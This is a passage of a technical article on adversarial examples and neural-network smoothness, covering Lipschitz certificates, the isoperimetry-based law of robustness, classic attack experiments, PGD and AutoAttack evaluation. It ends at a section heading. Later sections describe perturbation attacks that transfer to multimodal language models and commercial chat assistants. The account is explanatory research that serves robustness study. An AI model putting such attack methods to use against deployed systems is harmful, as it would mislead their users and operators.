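# Adversarial examples, the smoothness of neural networks, and the isoperimetry argument about model size

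## What it means for a neural network to be smooth

An adversarial example is an input to a machine-learning model that someone has changed by a small, deliberately chosen amount to make the model's answer wrong. The best-known cases are photographs. A neural network labels the original correctly but gives the altered copy a different label, even though a person sees no difference between the two. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, reported the effect in deep networks that were otherwise accurate.

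Adversarial examples are a failure of smoothness. In this literature, a function is smooth when a small change in its input produces only a small change in its output, whereas mathematicians often use the word for functions that have derivatives. Bubeck and Sellke (2021) later proved in *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry* that, under a geometric condition on the data, a model with few parameters cannot both fit noisy data closely and be smooth.

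### Scores, perturbations and margins

A network takes an image as a list of d numbers. In MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, each image has 28 by 28 pixels, so d = 784. The network computes one score for each class from this list, and the map from the input to these scores is the score function, F. A separate step then picks the class with the highest score.

A classifier's scores can change gradually, but its choice of class jumps from one label to another. *Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026) points out that any classifier that gives more than one answer, even a perfect one, is discontinuous where the winning class changes. So when researchers call a classifier smooth, they mean that its score function F is smooth.

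A perturbation is a list of d numbers added to the input, and its size depends on the norm. The l2 norm is ordinary Euclidean length, the square root of the sum of the squared changes. The l-infinity norm is the largest change to any one coordinate. If brightness runs from 0 to 1, shifting all 784 pixels of an MNIST image by 0.1 gives a perturbation of l-infinity size 0.1 and l2 size 0.1 × √784 = 2.8. Turning a single black pixel white gives size 1 in both norms. The first change is smaller in l-infinity but larger in l2, so a perturbation radius r, the largest change allowed, means little without a stated norm.

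*Mathematical theory of deep learning* (Petersen and Zech, 2025) defines an adversarial example by comparing the trained classifier with a "ground truth", which represents how a person would label the input. An altered input is adversarial if it lies within a stated radius of the original, the ground truth gives both the same label, and the classifier is right on the original but wrong on the altered input. The ground-truth condition excludes changes that alter the correct label, such as turning a 3 into an 8.

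The margin of an input is its distance, in the space of images, to the nearest input that the model classifies differently. It determines whether a small perturbation can change the classification, but it is hard to compute. The score margin is the difference between the model's two highest output scores, so a single run of the network is enough to compute it.

### From a score margin to a safe radius

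The Lipschitz constant connects the two. A score function has Lipschitz constant at most L if, for every pair of inputs x and x′,

‖F(x) − F(x′)‖ ≤ L ‖x − x′‖.

The Lipschitz constant of a network F, written Lip(F), is the largest ratio of output change to input change over all pairs of inputs. If F outputs a single differentiable score, Lip(F) is its steepest slope. The value depends on the norms used to measure these changes. The local Lipschitz constant is the largest such ratio among inputs near a given point.

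Take the simplest case, with two classes and one score, where the model answers "panda" if F(x) is positive and "wombat" if it is negative. To change the answer, a perturbation has to move the score from F(x) to the other side of zero, a distance of at least |F(x)|. A perturbation of size r moves the score by at most L·r. Hence no perturbation smaller than

|F(x)| / L

can change the answer. With a score of 2 and a Lipschitz constant of 10, the answer is fixed within a radius of 0.2. Petersen and Zech state this as a proposition, and the constant in front of L for two classes with a single score is simply 1.

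Networks with many classes have a vector of scores, and a factor of √2 enters. Tsuzuku, Sato and Sugiyama (2018), in *Lipschitz-Margin Training*, showed that no perturbation of l2 size below

(score margin) / (√2 · L)

can change a correct answer, where L now bounds the movement of the whole score vector. The factor arises because the leader can fall while the runner-up rises. To close a gap of m at the least cost, each score moves by m/2, and a vector with those two entries has length m/√2. A two-class network with two separate outputs can use either formula. If L belongs to the pair of scores, the √2 stays; if it belongs to their difference, F₁ − F₂, the √2 goes.

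The score margin and the Lipschitz constant each mean little without the other. Multiplying all of a network's scores by ten also multiplies its score margin and Lipschitz constant by ten, but it doesn't change any answer or any margin in image space. Training a network to be more confident can therefore leave it just as easy to fool. *Certified Robustness via Dynamic Margin Maximization and Improved Lipschitz Regularization* (2023) makes this point in arguing for enlarging the margin in image space directly.

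A radius obtained in this way is a certificate, a proof that the answer is stable. Brau and colleagues add that it is no proof that the answer is correct, since a network can be stably wrong. It is also usually too cautious. The exact Lipschitz constant of a large network is very hard to compute, so researchers often fall back on an upper bound, which they get by multiplying the constants of the layers. Ten layers with a constant of 2 each give a bound of 1,024, although the layers may never all stretch the same direction at once. Tsuzuku and colleagues arrange the resulting losses in a chain:

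score margin / computed bound ≤ score margin / global constant ≤ score margin / local constant ≤ smallest adversarial perturbation

(with the √2 left out). A tiny certificate is therefore weak evidence that a network is fragile, because the bound may be loose.

The local Lipschitz constant gives larger radii, but it holds only inside the neighbourhood over which it was computed. If the constant is 4 within distance 0.3 of the input and the two-class score is 2, dividing the score by the constant gives a radius of 0.5, but the proof covers only distances up to 0.3.

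Robust accuracy is the share of test inputs that a model still classifies correctly under the strongest attack tried within a stated radius. Certified accuracy is the share for which the model is proven correct everywhere within that radius. An attack can miss an adversarial example that exists, and a proof method can fail on an input that is safe, so the true share of inputs on which the model is robust lies between the two figures. Adversarial training trains the network on inputs perturbed to maximise its loss (its measured error). It is meant to raise robust accuracy and does not provide a proof of robustness.

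### Why researchers expected networks to be smooth

The expectation of smoothness is older than deep learning. *Representation Learning* (Bengio, Courville and Vincent, 2012) lists smoothness first among the general assumptions a learning machine can make about the world. It calls smoothness the "most basic prior", meaning that if x is close to x′, then f(x) should be close to f(x′). Images seem to fit this assumption. In an example from the thesis *On discretisation drift and smoothness regularisation in neural network training* (2023), an image of a dog still shows a dog after a few pixels have changed.

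Kernel methods, a family of learning algorithms that includes support vector machines, explicitly assume that similar inputs should get similar outputs. A kernel is a function that measures how similar two inputs are. The common Gaussian kernel gives 1 for identical inputs and falls towards 0 as the distance between them grows. The method's prediction is a weighted sum of the new input's similarities to the training examples, so nearby examples influence it most. Two nearly identical inputs have nearly the same similarity to each training example, so they get nearly the same prediction.

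A kernel defines its own distance between inputs, and *Lipschitz and Hölder Continuity in Reproducing Kernel Hilbert Spaces* (2023) proves that every function in the kernel's space is Lipschitz in that distance, with the function's norm (roughly, the size of its weights, taking the overlap between examples into account) as a Lipschitz constant. For a Gaussian kernel of width s, the kernel distance is at most the Euclidean distance divided by s, so the function's ordinary Lipschitz constant is at most its norm divided by s. This bound is weak when the norm is large. A kernel machine that fits two neighbouring examples with opposite labels needs a large norm and is steep between them.

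Bengio and colleagues thought that smoothness was a correct assumption but too weak, and they asked for methods that "do not rely exclusively on the smoothness assumption". A learner that relies on it alone needs training examples near every bend of the function it is learning, and the number of bends can grow exponentially with the number of factors that interact in the data. Twenty factors with two settings each, for example, have about a million combinations. Deep networks were meant to do better by learning features they could reuse across many regions of the input space, including regions far from any training example.

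Szegedy and colleagues pointed out an unstated assumption in the argument for depth. The argument was about distant generalisation, such as recognising an object from a new viewpoint, where the two images are far apart pixel by pixel. It assumed that a network would also generalise in the immediate neighbourhood of a training example. High test accuracy does not ensure this, because it is an average over inputs drawn from the data and puts no limit on the Lipschitz constant, which is a maximum over all inputs, including those no camera would ever produce. The assumption was still a natural one to make about a network that did well on new photographs, since a new photograph usually differs from every training image by far more than an invisible perturbation does.

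### In what sense a network can be "discontinuous"

Most image networks use the ReLU, an operation that replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves positive numbers unchanged. The ReLU and the weighted sums between ReLU layers are continuous, so the score function is continuous too. Szegedy and colleagues describe the mappings that deep networks learn as "fairly discontinuous" in their abstract, but this cannot be literally true of the score function. Petersen and Zech show that every ReLU network is a continuous function made of finitely many flat pieces, and that every function of that kind can be represented by some ReLU network. Because there are finitely many pieces, one of them is the steepest, so the Lipschitz constant is finite. Brau and colleagues extend the point to all feed-forward networks built from standard layers, except attention layers.

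Whether a network seems smooth depends on the scale at which it is examined. Suppose a function of one variable is 0 up to some point, rises in a straight line to 1 over the next thousandth of a unit, and stays there. It is continuous, with a Lipschitz constant of 1,000, but it looks like a jump to anyone who can only make out differences of a hundredth. Likewise, a network seems to jump if its score reverses within a perturbation too small to see. Knowing that a network is continuous, or even Lipschitz, is therefore of little use without knowing how large the constant is compared with the score margin, at the distances that matter for the task.

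### Noise, fitting and the number of parameters

To relate smoothness to model size, let n be the number of training examples and p the number of parameters, the adjustable numbers that training sets. By the classical rule, satisfying n equations takes about n unknowns, so a model with about n parameters can in general fit every example. A model is overparametrized when it has many more parameters than training examples. For example, a network with 3 million parameters trained on MNIST's 60,000 images has 50 parameters per image.

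Labels are often partly random even when the input is fully known. The noise level, sigma squared, is the average variance of the label given the input. Suppose the true labels are +1 and −1, and one label in ten is flipped at random. For an input whose true label is +1, the recorded label averages 0.8 and has variance 1 − 0.64 = 0.36. The best possible predictor outputs 0.8 for that input, and its expected squared error on new data is 0.36.

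On the training data, however, a model can do better by memorising the flips. A model interpolates when it fits every training label exactly, including the noise, so its training error is zero. Epsilon is how far the training error is below the noise level. In this example, a model that interpolates has an epsilon of 0.36.

Memorising noise can make a function less smooth. If two inputs are 0.1 apart and have labels +1 and −1, any function that fits both has a Lipschitz constant of at least 20. But Bubeck and Sellke note that points drawn uniformly from a high-dimensional unit sphere are almost certainly all at least 1 apart, unless there are enormously many of them, and that a smooth function can then fit any labels.

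### Isoperimetry

The condition that Bubeck and Sellke place on the data is isoperimetry. The name comes from the old geometrical problem of how little boundary a region of given volume can have. In their definition a distribution of inputs satisfies it with constant c if, for every bounded function f with Lipschitz constant L and every deviation t ≥ 0,

P(|f(x) − E f| ≥ t) ≤ 2 exp(−d t² / (2 c L²)).

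Here x is a random input, E f is the average value of f, and the inputs are scaled to have length about 1. The condition means that a smooth function of a high-dimensional random input is nearly constant on most of the data. Suitably scaled Gaussian distributions and uniform distributions on spheres and cubes satisfy it with a moderate c.

Let d = 1,000 and L = c = 1. For a deviation of 0.1, the exponent is −5 and the bound is about 0.013, so at most about 1.3% of inputs give a value that far from the average. For a deviation of 0.2, the exponent is −20 and the bound falls to about 4 × 10⁻⁹. For example, the function that returns the first coordinate of a point on the unit sphere has a Lipschitz constant of 1 and values from −1 to 1. In 1,000 dimensions, a typical coordinate is only about 0.03 in size because the squares of all 1,000 coordinates add up to 1, and a randomly chosen point almost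 never has a first coordinate near 1.

The bound becomes uninformative if the function is too steep or the dimension is too low. With L = 10 and the same deviation of 0.2, the right-hand side is about 1.6, which rules out nothing because a probability is never more than 1. With d = 10, L = 1 and a deviation of 0.1, it is about 1.9. For real images, the relevant d may be the effective dimension, the number of independent directions in which the data vary, which is usually far below the number of pixels.

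Isoperimetry limits the share of possible inputs on which a smooth function can differ much from its average. The function can still take chosen values at a finite number of training points by having a small bump at each one. Its parameters have to encode those bumps, which is why the number of parameters matters.

### Three claims to keep apart

Discussions of adversarial examples often run together three claims that need different evidence.

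One claim about smoothness is that the networks produced by existing training procedures are steep near the data. Researchers can test this by attacking networks or measuring their slopes. A positive result holds for the networks examined, but it doesn't show whether a function that training did not find could classify the same images just as well with gentler slopes.

Whether the data permit a smoother classifier depends on how far apart the classes lie. For a fixed training set with two classes and no contradictory labels, Petersen and Zech prove that some ReLU network classifies every example correctly and has no adversarial example within a certain distance of any of them, namely half the smallest distance between examples of opposite classes. The result covers only the neighbourhoods of the training examples. A network could satisfy it and still be useless on new images, so claiming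 that a smoother classifier exists for a real task also requires evidence about accuracy on unseen data.

Bubeck and Sellke's law of robustness gives a lower bound on the Lipschitz constant of any model that fits the training data below the noise level. The bound applies to every such function that a model with p parameters can represent, whether or not training would ever find it. Under the law's assumptions, a model must be large to fit this well and be smooth, but size does not guarantee smoothness. A large network may still not be smooth because nothing in its training favored smoothness, and in that case adding more parameters may not help.

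## Attack experiments on trained networks

An attack is a procedure that searches for an adversarial example near a given input. Szegedy and colleagues ran the founding experiments. They took an image x, chose a wrong label l, and looked for the smallest perturbation δ that would make the network answer l:

minimise ‖δ‖₂ subject to f(x + δ) = l and x + δ ∈ [0, 1]ᵈ.

Here f is the class the network picks, and the second condition keeps every pixel between black and white. The length of the shortest solution over all wrong labels is the margin of x.

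This problem is hard to solve directly, because a label gives no hint about which small change would bring another label closer. Szegedy and colleagues therefore worked with the loss, which falls gradually as the network's probability for l rises. Within the same pixel limits, they minimised

c|δ| + loss(x + δ, l).

The constant c sets the penalty on the size of the perturbation. When c is high, the best solution is to leave the image unchanged, while a low c allows a large change to reach l. They solved the problem for different values of c with box-constrained L-BFGS, a standard gradient-based method that keeps each variable within fixed limits. They specify the minimum c that works, but because c multiplies the size of δ, the smallest successful perturbation comes from the largest c that still produces the label l.

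The procedure would find the shortest perturbation if the loss were convex, because any local minimum would then be a global minimum. A neural network's loss is not convex, so a shorter perturbation than the one found may exist.

### The distances they found

On MNIST they attacked three linear classifiers, two networks with two hidden layers each, and a classifier built on an autoencoder (a network that learns to reproduce its input). The linear classifiers differed in weight decay, a penalty on large weights. Distortion in the table is the root-mean-square change per pixel, averaged over the training images, when the attack had reduced the model's accuracy on those images to 0%. Each image has 784 pixels, so multiplying the distortion by √784 = 28 gives the average l2 length of the change.

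| Model | Test error on clean images | Average distortion | Average l2 length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, weak weight decay | 7.4% | 0.062 | 1.7 |
| Linear, medium weight decay | 9.4% | 0.10 | 2.8 |
| Linear, strong weight decay | 20% | 0.14 | 3.9 |
| Two hidden layers of 100 units | 1.64% | 0.058 | 1.6 |
| Two hidden layers of 200 units | 1.54% | 0.065 | 1.8 |
| Autoencoder with 400 units | 1.9% | 0.086 | 2.4 |

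For comparison, they added Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 1 to the digits, roughly 16 times the distortion that caused the two-layer networks to misclassify them. People could hardly read the noisy digits, but network accuracy was still 51%.

Photographs needed even less change. For AlexNet, a convolutional network trained on the large collection of labelled photographs called ImageNet, the average distortion over 64 images was 0.0065, less than two of the 255 brightness steps in an ordinary digital image. Szegedy and colleagues printed a random selection of the altered photographs, all of which AlexNet labelled "ostrich". They also attacked a car detector built on a network with about a billion parameters, trained on some 10 million unlabelled YouTube images. After small perturbations to pictures of cars, the detector no longer recognised them. They report finding a close adversarial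 example for every network and every sample they studied.

### Transfer to other networks

A perturbation tuned to one network might work only because of quirks in that network's training. To test this, Szegedy and colleagues gave each model the images they had distorted for the others. The 100-unit network misclassified 20.3% of the images made for the 200-unit network, and the 200-unit network misclassified 6.6% of those made for the 100-unit network. Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.1, which is larger than either distortion, caused no errors in either network.

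Some of the other transfer figures look stronger than they are. The linear classifier with strong weight decay misclassified 21.1% of the images made for the 100-unit network, but it already misclassified 21.2% of the undistorted training images, so the perturbation had no measurable effect on it.

A stricter experiment also varied the training data, splitting the 60,000 MNIST training images into two halves. Two networks of different shapes were trained on one half and a third network on the other. The attacks used test images that none of the networks had trained on. Minimal perturbations made for a network trained on one half transferred only weakly to networks trained on the other, causing error rates of 5.1% to 8.2%, compared with 2.2% to 2.6% for random noise of about the same size.

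This weakness is partly due to the method. A minimal perturbation is only just large enough to change the first network's answer, so it may not fool another network whose boundary lies slightly further away. When Szegedy and colleagues enlarged the perturbations to a distortion of 0.1, the error rates across the two halves rose to between 22% and 50%, while random noise of that size caused error rates below 3%. The networks had therefore learned similar weaknesses from separate samples of digits, which overfitting to particular training images can't easily explain.

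A small network trained on a continually changing pool of adversarial examples reached a test error below 1.2%, compared with 1.6% using weight decay alone and about 1.3% using dropout, a technique that randomly switches off units during training. The gain appeared only when training included adversarial examples for the outputs of each layer, not just for the input images. These error rates are for ordinary test images and do not measure resistance to new attacks.

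### What they inferred about smoothness

Szegedy and colleagues concluded that the smoothness assumption behind many kernel methods does not hold for deep networks. The distances they measured support the narrower claim that nearly every image they tried was close to one the network labeled differently.

But the table also suggests that this is not erratic behaviour peculiar to deep networks. Fooling the linear classifier with weak weight decay took about the same distortion as fooling the two-layer networks. A linear classifier's scores have the same slope everywhere, so they cannot jump suddenly in one place. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) later attributed adversarial examples to this kind of linear behaviour.

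In 2013, Szegedy and colleagues tried to explain how a network could do well on new images when almost every one of them had a misclassified image close to it. They described adversarial examples as low-probability "pockets" that random sampling around an image would rarely find. They suggested that adversarial examples might have an extremely low probability and still lie near virtually every test image, just as a real number drawn at random is almost certainly not rational even though there is a rational number between any two real numbers. They presented this as a possible explanation and said that they did not know how often adversarial examples occur.

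The comparison cannot be literally true, because the score margin of a correctly classified image guarantees a radius around it with no adversarial examples. By the same argument, an adversarial example where a wrong class has the highest score is surrounded by other misclassified points, which together fill a region with positive volume. The guess could still hold in a looser form, with misclassified regions that are tiny, scattered and close to every image.

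### Random and worst-case perturbations

The comparison of random and worst-case perturbations in *Robustness of classifiers* (Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard, 2016) is relevant to this looser version. The reasoning is easiest to follow when the decision boundary, the surface where two classes have equal scores, is flat.

Let ρ be the l2 distance from an image to the decision boundary. A worst-case perturbation goes straight towards the boundary and has length ρ. A random direction in d dimensions is almost parallel to the boundary, since only about 1/√d of each step typically goes towards it. The image therefore has to move roughly √d · ρ in a random direction before its label changes. For the ImageNet networks in these experiments, √d is about 400.

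They then studied a case between these two extremes. Choose a random subspace with m dimensions, and let the attacker use the best direction inside it. That direction typically has a share of about √(m/d) pointing at the boundary, so the required length is about

√(d/m) · ρ.

If the attacker may use only a random 1% of the dimensions, the perturbation has to be about 10 times as long as the unrestricted one. On a large photograph, it may still be hard to see.

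Fawzi and colleagues proved that the same factor holds, up to constants, for curved boundaries if the curvature is small enough. They measured curvature by the largest ball that fits against the boundary on either side without crossing it. A large ball means a nearly flat boundary. The smaller m is, the flatter the boundary has to be.

Their experiments compared this prediction with four trained networks: a small one on MNIST, another on CIFAR-10 (small colour photographs in ten classes), and two larger ones on ImageNet. They drew a new random subspace for each of 1,000 images and computed the ratio of the measured to the predicted length. When the subspace had a quarter of the dimensions, the average ratio was between 1.00 and 1.01. When it had one hundredth, the average was between 1.04 and 1.10, although individual images varied more, especially on MNIST. Two-dimensional slices through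 the networks' decision boundaries also looked nearly flat, except where several classes met.

Searching only a random subspace with 1% of the dimensions, the attacker found adversarial examples at almost exactly the distance that a flat boundary predicts. Such a search would usually miss them if they lay in small scattered pockets, so the misclassified region near an image appears to be broad, with a nearly flat boundary. Random noise seldom reaches this region because it moves the image mostly parallel to the boundary.

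The same geometry accounts for much of what Szegedy and colleagues saw. Adding Gaussian noise with standard deviation s to each pixel moves an image towards a flat boundary by a random amount that also has standard deviation s, however many pixels there are. For the 100-unit MNIST network, the adversarial changes had an average length of 1.6. With s = 0.1, this distance is 16 standard deviations, and the recorded error was 0%. With s = 0.3, it is still more than 5 standard deviations, which would make errors extremely rare, but the recorded rate was 5%. Some images must lie closer to a boundary than the average, and the distances found by the attack may be longer than the true ones.

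Goodfellow and colleagues tested more directly whether adversarial examples lie in small pockets. They moved an MNIST image of a 4 along a single adversarial direction and recorded the scores of all ten classes. The wrong answers filled long unbroken stretches of the line, and they concluded that space is not full of finely spaced pockets resembling the rational numbers. Their plot follows one image, so Fawzi and colleagues' averages over 1,000 images, which also contradict the comparison with rational numbers, are stronger evidence. Szegedy and colleagues were still right that random sampling rarely finds adversarial examples and that most images have one nearby.

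Resistance to noise is a poor guide to resistance to attack. Goodfellow and colleagues trained networks on digits with random noise added to every pixel, then measured the networks' error rates under attack. The rates were 86.2% and 90.4% for two kinds of noise, against 89.4% for a network trained without noise. Fawzi and Fawzi (2018), in *Robustness of classifiers to uniform ℓp and Gaussian noise*, extended the analysis to other kinds of random noise and reported that their bounds accurately predicted the behaviour of deep image classifiers.

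### How attacks became standardised

L-BFGS was too slow for large-scale testing. Goodfellow and colleagues introduced a much faster attack, the fast gradient sign method. It computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the image once, then shifts every pixel by the full radius r in whichever direction increases the loss.

Projected gradient descent, or PGD, repeats the idea in smaller steps. After each step, the attack moves the image back into the permitted set if it has left it. With an l-infinity radius of 8/255, for example, it limits each pixel's change to 8/255 and keeps brightness between 0 and 1. Some versions begin at a random point near the original and restart several times. PGD became the most popular test of robustness because it took little compute and usually worked well.

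It could also fail badly. *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) traced many failures to a fixed step size and the cross-entropy loss. Cross-entropy depends on the probability the network gives to the correct class. When this probability is very close to 1, the gradient is so small that the computer rounds it to zero, and the attack has no direction to follow. Multiplying a network's scores by a large constant can cause this without changing any of its answers.

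One CIFAR-10 network had 81.3% accuracy on clean images. An attack based on cross-entropy lowered its accuracy only to 79.7%, which made the network look almost immune. Other attacks with the same radius lowered its accuracy to about 40%.

Croce and Hein's remedy, AutoAttack, combines four attacks with settings that the user does not have to tune:

- a version of PGD that adjusts its own step size and uses cross-entropy;
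- the same method with a loss that does not change when all scores are multiplied by a constant;
- FAB, which looks for the shortest perturbation that changes the label;
- Square Attack, which tries random changes and uses only the network's scores, without gradients.

AutoAttack counts an image as a failure of the network if any of its four attacks succeeds. Croce and Hein ran it on 49 published models that involved no randomness, most of them designed to resist attacks. For all but one, it found a lower robust accuracy than the original paper had reported, often by more than 10 percentage points. One CIFAR-10 model fell from a reported 31.4% to zero, and one MNIST model from 64.25% to zero. Adversarial training held up better. The CIFAR-10 model that Madry and colleagues (2018) trained with it fell from 47.0% to 44.0%.

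A common test also made results comparable. RobustBench, a public leaderboard, lists each defence's accuracy under AutoAttack and its lowest accuracy under any known attack. The lowest accuracy matters because a stronger attack may always appear, and Croce and Hein proposed AutoAttack only as a minimal test for new defences. By 2022 RobustBench covered more than 120 defence models, according to *Reliable Robustness Evaluation via Automatically Constructed Attack Ensembles* (2022).

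### Why only a successful attack is conclusive

Anyone can verify a successful attack by measuring the perturbation and running the network on the altered image. The network is not robust at an input if a perturbation within the radius makes its answer wrong without changing the correct label, regardless of how the attacker found the perturbation. Networks that deliberately add randomness are a partial exception because their answer to the same image can vary from run to run, so Croce and Hein averaged the results for these networks over five runs.

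A failed attack shows only that one search found no adversarial example. The permitted set contains far too many images to check, and the search can stall where the loss is flat or stop too early. For example, against one defence that Croce and Hein tested, the gradient-based attack FAB found no adversarial examples and left accuracy at its clean value of 79.3%. Square Attack, which uses random changes instead, lowered it to 20.4%.

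Sometimes an attack's results show that it missed adversarial examples. Shirian, Vadaei and Hemmat (2026), in *How Much Do ℓ1 Attacks Need Concentrated Perturbations?*, attacked an ImageNet classifier with a limit on the l1 norm, the sum of the absolute changes to all pixel values. The attack succeeded on 63.5% of images. When they added a limit on how much any single value could change, it succeeded on 67.25%. Every perturbation allowed in the second run was also allowed in the first, so the first run must have missed some adversarial examples.

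Low success rates need the same caution. *Breaking the weakest link to evade vision language models* (2026) tested a targeted attack, which has to produce one particular wrong answer. The attack succeeded more than 45% of the time on Granite-Vision-3.2-2B at larger radii, but only about 2% of the time on Phi-3.5-Vision, which the paper calls highly robust. The 2% result shows only that this attack rarely produced the chosen answer on that model. A different attack might do better, and an attacker who would accept any wrong answer has an easier task.

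Robust accuracy is therefore only an upper limit on the true share of safe images, but certified accuracy, which is a lower limit, occasionally comes close to it. Croce and Hein tested one MNIST network that came with a proof that at least 93.32% of test images were safe within an l-infinity radius of 0.3. AutoAttack left it with 93.96% accuracy, so the true share at that radius is known to within less than one percentage point. Most large networks have no comparable proof, so their true share cannot be known this precisely.

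### Do current vision models still fail?

Ordinarily trained image classifiers can still be fooled by small changes to their inputs. Shirian and colleagues attacked two widely used ImageNet architectures, ResNet-50 and the transformer ViT-B/16, allowing a total l1 change of 20. In one of their settings, no colour value could change by more than 4/255, so the budget was enough to shift 1,275 of the roughly 150,000 values in a standard input image by that amount. This attack succeeded on 85% of the images that ResNet-50 had classified correctly and 67% of those that ViT-B/16 had.

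Models that answer questions about pictures are also vulnerable to adversarial examples, because the networks that process their images are. *Investigating Adversarial Robustness of Multi-modal Large Language Models* (2026) tested LLaVA-1.5-7B, an open model that connects a language model to an image network called CLIP. Attacks with an l-infinity radius of 4/255 reduced its average score for describing images from 100.3 to 9.6, and its average accuracy in answering questions about them from 54.6% to 14.0%. Fox, Buchanan and Papadopoulos (2025), in *Adversarial Robustness of Vision in Open Foundation Models*, found that Meta's Llama 3.2 Vision lost less accuracy under attack than a larger version of LLaVA, although its accuracy without an attack was lower.

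Evidence on commercial models is harder to get because outsiders cannot compute their gradients. Attackers build perturbations on models they can inspect and hope that these transfer, as they did between Szegedy and colleagues' MNIST networks. *Where Can We Fool the Model's Mind?* (2026) presents examples that transferred to GPT-5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.6 through their ordinary browser interfaces, including a picture of a panda altered towards a picture containing a dog. Individual examples show that these failures occur, but not how often.

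Adversarially trained classifiers do much better, though attacks still cause many errors. In *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026) tested four strong ones on 1,000 ImageNet photographs. Their accuracy was 71% to 80% on clean images and 42% to 62% under AutoAttack at an l-infinity radius of 4/255. All four had higher accuracy under 100-step PGD, by up to 4.3 percentage points, because PGD missed some failures that AutoAttack found. The adversarially trained ImageNet model that Croce and Hein tested at the same radius in 2020 kept only 27.6% accuracy.

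These figures apply only within the chosen radius. Reznik and colleagues also generated images without this limit, looking for ones that two robust classifiers confidently labeled differently, and asked 60 people to choose between the two labels. They then tested 17 other robust classifiers that hadn't been used to make the images. These agreed with individual people 67% of the time on average, while people agreed with one another 81% of the time. A classifier can therefore be stable under small pixel changes and still have different boundaries between classes than people do.

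### From a successful attack to a slope

An attack can also give a lower limit on steepness. By the certificate formula for many classes, an attack that succeeds at l2 distance ρ proves that

local Lipschitz constant ≥ (score margin) / (√2 · ρ)

in the ball of radius ρ around the input. With a score margin of 10 and a perturbation of length 1.6, the constant is at least 4.4. A shorter successful perturbation would raise this limit. Szegedy and colleagues published distances but not score margins, so their tables show that the boundaries were close without giving the slopes in numbers. The limit also applies only around the attacked images and may be well below the steepest slope nearby.

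A successful perturbation looks the same whether a network is steep because many small effects add up across thousands of pixels, because its training did not reward a smoother function, or because it has too few parameters to fit its data smoothly. If the perturbation also fools other networks, an accident of a single training run is a less likely cause, but several explanations remain possible.

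Attacking a model also cannot show whether a smoother one could do the same job. Szegedy and colleagues tested three linear classifiers of handwritten digits. Stronger weight decay more than doubled the average distortion of the adversarial examples, from 0.062 to 0.14, but raised the test error from 7.4% to 20%. This result does not show that other kinds of function face the same trade-off.

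## Why a tiny perturbation can change the output so much

Szegedy and colleagues suspected that adversarial examples exist because deep networks are too irregular. Goodfellow and colleagues proposed nearly the opposite, that the output of even a function as regular as a weighted sum can change a lot under an imperceptible perturbation if it has enough inputs.

### Small changes that add up

Suppose a score is a weighted sum of the pixel values, with one weight per value. An attacker who may change each value by at most r does best by raising every value that has a positive weight and lowering every value that has a negative one. Each value then adds r times the size of its weight, and the score moves by

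r × (|w₁| + |w₂| + … + |w_d|) = r · m · d,

where m is the average size of a weight. The limit on each pixel stays the same as the image gets larger, but the total effect grows in proportion to d.

A common input size for photographs is 224 by 224 pixels in three colours, which gives d = 150,528 input values. Suppose every weight is 0.01 or −0.01, and every input value shifts by 1/255, a single brightness step. If every shift has the same sign as its weight, the score moves by 150,528 × 0.01 / 255 ≈ 5.9. If the shifts have random signs, their contributions mostly cancel, and the score typically moves by √150,528 × 0.01 / 255 ≈ 0.015. The two perturbations have the same size in every norm and are equally hard to see, but their effects differ by a factor of 388, the square root of the dimension.

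Goodfellow and colleagues point out that an ordinary digital image doesn't record anything finer than 1/255 of the brightness range, so smaller changes shouldn't affect a sensible classifier's output. But a weighted sum responds in proportion to each small change.

High dimension alone does not make a linear classifier fragile, however. Its l-infinity margin is its score divided by the sum of the sizes of its weights, and both may grow with the dimension d. Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, describes a task where this happens. Every image is either all black (−1) or all white (+1), with noise of up to 0.1 on each pixel value. A linear classifier can add up the pixel values and take the sign of the sum. The sum for a white image is at least 0.9 · d, and a perturbation of size r lowers it by at most r · d, so the classifier withstands any r below 0.9, however many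 pixels there are. A linear classifier is fragile when the image's contributions to the score largely cancel, leaving a small score, while the attacker's contributions all push the score in the same direction.

### The gradient sign attack as a test

Deep networks are not weighted sums, but Goodfellow and colleagues argued that they behave much like them. Designers choose nearly linear parts because these are easier to train. The ReLU is one example, and another is the maxout unit, which outputs the largest of several weighted sums. If the loss J is close to a straight slope around the image, the most damaging perturbation of l-infinity size r is

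δ = r · sign(∇ₓJ),

which is the step that the fast gradient sign method takes. The attack's success rate is therefore also a test of the linear account.

| Model | Test images | r | Error under attack | Average confidence in the wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear (softmax) classifier | MNIST | 0.25 | 99.9% | 79.3% |
| Maxout network | MNIST | 0.25 | 89.4% | 97.6% |
| Convolutional maxout network | CIFAR-10, rescaled | 0.1 | 87.15% | 96.6% |
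| RBF network | MNIST | 0.25 | 55.4% | 1.2% |

A radial basis function (RBF) network is far from linear because it gives a high score only near certain stored points. It still misclassified many adversarial images, but its confidence fell from 60.6% on clean images to almost zero on the images that fooled it. Goodfellow and colleagues took this as support for their linearity explanation, though they also found that RBF units generalise poorly.

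The formula is exact for a linear classifier with two classes. One such classifier, which distinguished 3s from 7s, had an error rate of 1.6% without an attack and 99% under attack at r = 0.25.

The deep networks' high error rates are limited evidence that these networks are nearly linear, because the perturbations were large. Changing all 784 pixels of a digit by 0.25 gives an l2 length of 7, roughly four times the average change that fooled Szegedy and colleagues' two-layer networks. A perturbation this large can succeed even if the slope changes considerably along the way. The results show that the gradient at the image points in a useful direction, but not that it predicts the distance to the decision boundary.

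The linear account could also explain why adversarial examples transfer between models. Goodfellow and colleagues hypothesized that networks trained on similar data all come to resemble the same linear classifier, and so are vulnerable to perturbations in the same directions. They made adversarial examples for a deep maxout network and tested them on a linear classifier and an RBF network. When the maxout network and the linear classifier both misclassified an image, they chose the same wrong digit 84.6% of the time. For the maxout and RBF networks, the figure was 54.3%. They concluded that linear behaviour is a major cause of transfer but does not explain every shared mistake.

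### Following a network exactly along a line

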